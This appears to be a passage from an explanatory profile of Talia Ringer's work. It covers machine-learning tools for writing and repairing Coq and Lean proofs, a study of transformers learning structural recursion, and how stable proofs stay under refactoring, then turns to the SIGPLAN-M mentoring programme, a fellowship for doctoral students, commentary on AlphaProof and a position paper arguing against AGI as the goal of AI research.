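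Much of this success came from CoqHammer, without which Cobblestone proved only 25% and 16%. An average run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes. Kasibatla and colleagues also tried giving Cobblestone an outline of the proof or a list of relevant lemmas, as an engineer might. The totals rose to 58% and 55% when they included every theorem proved with or without such help.

### Data for proof repair

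These tools write proofs for theorems that lack them. Training a model to repair proofs after a change requires examples of real changes and the fixes people made. In *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (2023), Reichel, Henderson and colleagues began collecting such examples from the version histories of open-source Coq projects, matching old definitions and proofs with their new versions. This was a large job, and they recommended ways for proof assistant developers to make it easier. The first public sample, the *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), contained about 200 unique changes.

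Reichel went on to train language models for repair in *Neural approaches to theorem search & proof repair* (2024), a master's thesis that Ringer supervised. The resulting tool can search for relevant theorems while repairing a proof. Kaliszyk, Le and Rizkallah, researchers in Melbourne, also planned to use the dataset. *Towards Mining Robust Coq Proof Patterns*, their 2025 workshop proposal, suggested searching it for recurring fixes and turning them into templates.

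*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) introduced APRIL, a much larger collection for Lean, with 260,000 examples that pair failed proofs with error messages and corrections. After training on APRIL, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed larger open-source provers at repair. But APRIL's failed proofs were generated systematically, so the examples are closer to Baldur's second attempts than to the changes in Reichel's dataset.

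### Recursion and the PRICELESS project

PUMPKIN Pi depends on functions that convert one datatype to another, and these are usually recursive. In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers can learn such functions from examples. In structural recursion, a function calls itself only on smaller parts of its input, so it always finishes. To add two numbers, for example, a function can subtract one from the first, call itself to add what is left to the second, and then add one to the result.

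They chose two simple tasks. One was to add 1 to a binary number, where a carry may pass through several digits. The other was to list the contents of a tree in a given order, which requires recursion on both the left and right branches. They wrote the inputs and outputs as sequences of constructors. The constructors' names do not matter in this format, so a model cannot rely on what it has already learned about numbers or trees.

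An earlier paper, *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), had covered only small transformers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also tested larger pretrained models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found problems with each approach:

- Small transformers trained from scratch learned shortcuts instead of the recursive function. The shortcuts worked on most inputs but failed on certain cases that were rare in the training data.
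- Pretrained models with further training on the tasks did better if they had originally learned from code, but the way they split text into units could cause trouble.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled to work out the rule from examples in the prompt. When asked to carry out a recursive computation step by step, they sometimes made wrong steps or failed to stop.

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the shortcuts that the small models had learned and used them to explain specific failures. These shortcuts are stronger evidence than a low score because they show that a model can get most answers right without having learned the function. Other researchers had shown that someone could build a transformer to solve such tasks up to a fixed length, so the failures came from what the models learned from examples. The findings about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not apply to models from late 2026.

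Ringer's grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, addressed the same gap between learned and rule-based tools. The 24-month award began on 30 September 2023, according to *Talia Ringer receives DARPA Young Faculty Award* (Adams, 2024). It funded PRICELESS ("Proofs by Relation Integration and Compiler Elegance to Learn Even Semantic Subtleties"), a project to build machine learning tools that discover relations between datatypes and use them to automate proofs. The project was also meant to help machine learning systems handle situations unlike those in their training data.

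### Proofs by teams of agents

The success rates of Baldur and the other early tools no longer reflect what AI can do. Teams of AI agents can now write much longer computer-checked proofs than these tools could.

Cobblestone, by contrast, stopped after at most 20 proofs from its language model and was tested on individual theorems from existing projects. A success rate on such theorems is weak evidence of what a team of agents can do. But the agents' proofs, like Baldur's, are trustworthy because a proof assistant checked them.

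Writing proofs quickly solves only part of the problem of verifying software, because a specification can be long and mistaken, and engineers keep changing the program it describes. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, has a short statement that has not changed since the 17th century.

### Refactoring and maintenance

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) tested what happens to finished proofs when a program is refactored, meaning reorganised without changing what it does. In October 2026, they produced 458 refactored versions of small Lean programs from a benchmark called VERINA. For each version, Lean proved that it gives the same output as the original program on every input. Mandiga and Li then checked whether the original proof of correctness still worked unaltered.

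They used five kinds of change. The mildest gives the program's result a temporary name before returning it, and every proof still worked after this change. The other four move code into a helper function, move one branch of a conditional into a helper function, swap the two sides of an operation such as addition, or reverse a condition and swap its branches.

Excluding the mildest change, proofs by three specialised AI models survived between 32% and 44% of the refactorings on average, while the human-written proofs supplied with VERINA survived only 11.5%. The models also did better when Mandiga and Li compared proofs of the same programs. But VERINA's developers wrote the human proofs to check their benchmark and had no reason to make them durable. Almost all of those proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. Once the code has moved to a helper function, this step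 exposes only a call to the helper, and the later steps no longer apply.

Some model-written proofs avoided this by first stating that the function equals its original body, which Lean could still confirm by computation after the move. That statement could fail when a refactoring changed the body. Proofs that automatically simplified the program were more robust to those changes, so no single style was the most durable.

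Many of the failures were easy to fix. For 139 failures caused by moving code, Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to an existing tactic. This repaired 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones, or 109 in total. The model-written proofs were more likely to survive, but this edit fixed them less often when they broke.

The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and each specialised model could prove only about 14% to 16% of the original tasks. Most of the programs in the comparison with human proofs were only a few lines long. Stronger models might write more durable proofs, or replace broken ones easily enough that durability matters less. Mandiga and Li did not test either possibility, and they left out changes to algorithms and data representations, including the datatype changes that PUMPKIN Pi repairs.

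## Mentoring programmes, service and public writing on AI

Ringer has also started programmes for people who do this kind of research. The largest, SIGPLAN-M, pairs programming languages researchers with mentors at other institutions, for a year by default. It is part of SIGPLAN, the special interest group on programming languages within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society.

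### How SIGPLAN-M works

The field already held short mentoring workshops alongside its conferences. Ringer had found these workshops helpful, but told Seidlitz that everyone they knew who had gone far had also known the right people. A newcomer could get good advice at a workshop and still leave without a lasting contact. *Long-Term Mentoring for Computer Science Researchers* (Ruppel, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which Ringer co-wrote, recalls that early in the pandemic, people could form lasting connections in the field only if they already had some.

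Ringer launched the programme informally in 2020 and ran it from spreadsheets. It became official in January 2021, so SIGPLAN later gave 2020 as the founding date, while the university gave 2021.

People who want a mentor fill in a form about their reasons for joining and the topics they most want to discuss. The form lists suggested topics, including ones people may hesitate to raise, such as mental health, and has a space for naming anyone they want to avoid. A committee of junior researchers reads the forms and matches people by hand. The committee deliberately pairs people from different institutions, which gives mentees an outside view and usually means that the mentor has no power over their degree or funding.

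The volunteers introduce each pair by email. Their guide recommends using the first conversation to agree on how often to talk and what to keep confidential. A typical pair has a half-hour video call once a month. The volunteers check in every two months, and after a year each person can renew the match, ask for a new one or leave, though they can also leave earlier. Mentors advise on careers, graduate school and research in general, but they do not supervise research or supply projects.

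There are often more mentees than places. SIGPLAN gives priority on the waiting list to people who attended its mentoring workshops, members of marginalised groups, junior researchers with little access to the field, and anyone with an urgent need, such as a conflict with an adviser.

In July 2022, SIGPLAN-M had 328 mentees and 234 mentors in 41 countries. That September, SIGPLAN (2022) announced that Nadia Polikarpova would take over from Ringer as chair, the first step in a plan to rotate the leadership. In January 2026, the programme had about 380 mentees and 270 mentors, roughly 15% more of each than in 2022.

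Doctoral students were the largest group of mentees in 2022, with 135, followed by 53 undergraduates and 43 software engineers. The programme is also meant for senior researchers, who can find it hard to get any mentoring. But only 18 of the 328 mentees were faculty members, and 12 of those did not yet have tenure.

### Does it help?

Most of the evidence that SIGPLAN-M helps people comes from a survey at the end of its first year. Ruppel and colleagues received answers from 67 mentees and 51 mentors, who gave these average scores on a scale of 1 to 5:

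| Question | Mentees | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with your match? | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| How much did the mentee benefit? | 4.12 | 3.51 |

Mentors thought they helped less than mentees reported, so the organisers began telling mentors more about their impact. Dissatisfied mentors and mentees mostly complained about a lack of communication. One mentee had never heard from their mentor and lacked the courage to write first. A mentor suspected that a bad match sometimes caused the lack of communication, rather than the reverse, and Ruppel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell.

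These are good scores, but they are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and there was no comparison group without mentors. The organisers also had no easy way to find out whether mentees stayed in research. They were not sure this was the right measure, because a mentee may benefit from realising they would rather work in another field.

In individual accounts, some mentees said they had nobody nearby who worked on their subject and could not otherwise have got technical feedback. Mentors helped others find a doctoral place or a job, or recognise and leave an unhealthy environment. Transgender mentees asked for transgender mentors, which the organisers had not expected. The programme let these mentees ask discreetly, whereas searching in public could be dangerous.

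The chair spent about five hours a week on the work. Volunteers sent so many emails by hand that some email services marked them as spammers. They wanted better software but did not want to fully automate the matching, because they thought it needed human attention. Ruppel and colleagues complained that universities do not reward this kind of work in hiring, promotion or tenure decisions.

CALM, a similar programme for computer architecture (the design of processors and other hardware), started in January 2022. By that summer its pilot had 21 mentees and 13 mentors in seven countries. SIGPLAN credits Ringer with helping to start it, but architecture researchers had been gathering evidence for a long-term programme of their own while Ringer was setting up SIGPLAN-M.

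### The Computing Connections Fellowship

The Computing Connections Fellowship, which Ringer founded in 2022, helps doctoral students leave unhealthy environments. These students often depend on their adviser or department for funding, so they may not be able to afford to leave, even if a mentor helps them see that they need to. The fellowship is funded independently of the student's institution and pays for a visit to another one while the student looks for a longer-term solution.

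Ringer traces the idea to their own visit to San Diego as a doctoral student. They told Seidlitz that people in an unsafe situation cannot plan for the long term because they are busy getting through each day. The fellowship therefore gives students time away before they have to decide what to do next.

In June 2022, SIGPLAN (2022) asked for nominations to the selection committee, and doctoral students could volunteer. Members would read applications in confidence, talk to each applicant about their situation and award funding as applications came in. The pilot was limited to students in programming languages and closely related areas.

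By April 2023, partway through a planned two-year pilot, the fellowship had made two awards and arranged research visits for both students. Ringer was looking for donors and foundations so that the fellowship could expand to other areas of computer science. Two awards are too few to judge how well the approach works, and a fair test would also require tracking whether the students found a new adviser, changed university or went back to the same problem after their visits.

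### The Distinguished Service Award

SIGPLAN gave Ringer its Distinguished Service Award on 19 June 2023, at a conference in Orlando. Adams (2023) noted in *Ringer Awarded for Mentoring and Community Work* that the award usually goes to senior researchers. Ringer had finished their doctorate only two years before receiving it. Previous winners include Grossman, who helped restore programming languages to the recommended undergraduate curriculum.

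SIGPLAN gave three main grounds for the award in its citation: founding and chairing SIGPLAN-M, helping the architecture researchers start their programme, and founding the fellowship, for which Ringer raised the money and recruited the committee. To support the first, it cited the number of participants and two mentees' descriptions of the programme as "life changing" and "a career saver". Both also appear in the organisers' own article. The award is good evidence of what other researchers think of Ringer's service, but it adds no new evidence about how much the programmes help.

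Ringer said the award meant more to them than any research award could, because community work is bigger than one person's research.

### Proof as collaboration

Ringer also sees proof assistants as a way for more people to work together. Ringer presented this idea to mathematicians in *Proofs and Conversations*, a 2024 colloquium talk at the University of Illinois Department of Mathematics. Ringer discussed the connection between software engineering and machine-checked proof, and how mathematicians could use it to collaborate on a larger scale than ever before.

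Programmers who have never met can build one system if they agree on what each part should do. Mathematicians can divide a proof in a similar way. One person states a lemma, another proves it, and a third uses it without checking the proof by hand or knowing anything about its author, because the proof assistant's kernel has checked it. They still need to discuss and agree on the definitions and on which lemmas are worth proving.

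Ringer hopes that machine checking will let more people take part in the social process of mathematics, which is nearly the opposite of what DeMillo and colleagues expected from verification.

### AlphaProof

An AI system can contribute to a shared proof just as a stranger can, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of who or what wrote it. In November 2025, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. Ringer wrote the accompanying commentary, *Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test*.

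Like QEDCartographer, AlphaProof used reinforcement learning, but on a far larger scale. Its developers used AI to translate 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, then trained the system by having it try to prove them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, a result equivalent to a silver medal.

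If an automatic translation is wrong, a mathematician who relies on it could end up with a valid proof of something they did not mean, as an engineer can with a wrong specification. Mistranslations do little harm during training, because the system can still learn from proving the wrong statement.

AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. Olympiad problems are short, self-contained and known to have solutions, so they are a poor guide to research, where mathematicians may have to invent new definitions first. The agent teams of 2026 also have different limits from AlphaProof's in 2025.

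### The argument against AGI as a goal

Ringer and 15 co-authors took a more critical view of AI research in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), they argued that pursuing artificial general intelligence makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They identified six "traps" that exist elsewhere in AI research but that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse.

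The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the term AGI as if they agreed on its meaning. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but its reported agreement with Microsoft required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a benchmark that is easy for humans but impossible for AI. A system could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the shared term hiding this disagreement, not to disagreement itself, which they think has been useful in research on privacy and fairness.

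Vague goals also lead to bad science. If researchers don't say exactly what they are testing, they can interpret almost any result as progress. They may also describe a model's abilities in human terms, such as "imagination", without checking that the model has anything like the human ability. The shortcuts that Ringer and colleagues found in their study of recursion show that a good score can mislead.

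Two more traps concern how researchers choose their goals. They may treat a definition of intelligence as purely technical, although deciding which abilities count involves judging which are valuable. They may also adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. For example, deep learning succeeded after decades of neglect partly because hardware suited to parallel processing was available. Researchers now have strong incentives to chase top benchmark scores, even when those scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use.

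Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the fifth trap "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Developers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. "General" might refer to the variety of tasks, the variety of data, or performance on tasks unlike those in training, among other things. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system meant for any environment has no standard conditions to test under.

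The last trap is exclusion. AGI is supposed to affect everyone, yet few people have a say in its development. The cost of computing power gives large companies an advantage over even the best-funded universities, and AI researchers often overlook what psychologists and other specialists already know.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended stating goals specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing the goals. The second recommendation could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches.

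### A better definition of AGI?

Supporters of AGI could accept most of these criticisms and respond by defining it better. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues tried this in 2023. They separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and proposed standards similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledged that this approach might avoid some of the traps, and could not rule out a version of AGI that avoided more of them.

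Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had three reasons for rejecting AGI as the field's main goal. People often want AGI to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "intelligence" and "general" also attract hype, however carefully researchers define them, and this helps people who want more money and power. Finally, if the field needs one overall goal, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings.

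The first reason is convincing only against people who want AGI to take priority over everything else. A university or funder could support work on AGI as one goal among many. The second depends on how the term "AGI" affects research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues gave many examples of hype and weak methods, but they did not compare AGI research with other machine learning research to see whether it is worse. Benchmark chasing could easily continue even if everyone stopped using the term.

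Their alternative goal is also vague, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. They answered that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic deliberation could settle some of the disagreement. This is reasonable, but Morris and colleagues could also say that public deliberation could settle the standards for AGI.

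Supporters of AGI can also argue that pursuing generality has not prevented practical results, because companies that aim for AGI have recently built general-purpose models that are useful for specific work, including the agent-built proofs of 2026. But those proofs had a precise goal, getting a proof assistant to accept a proof of a stated theorem, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more goals of that kind.
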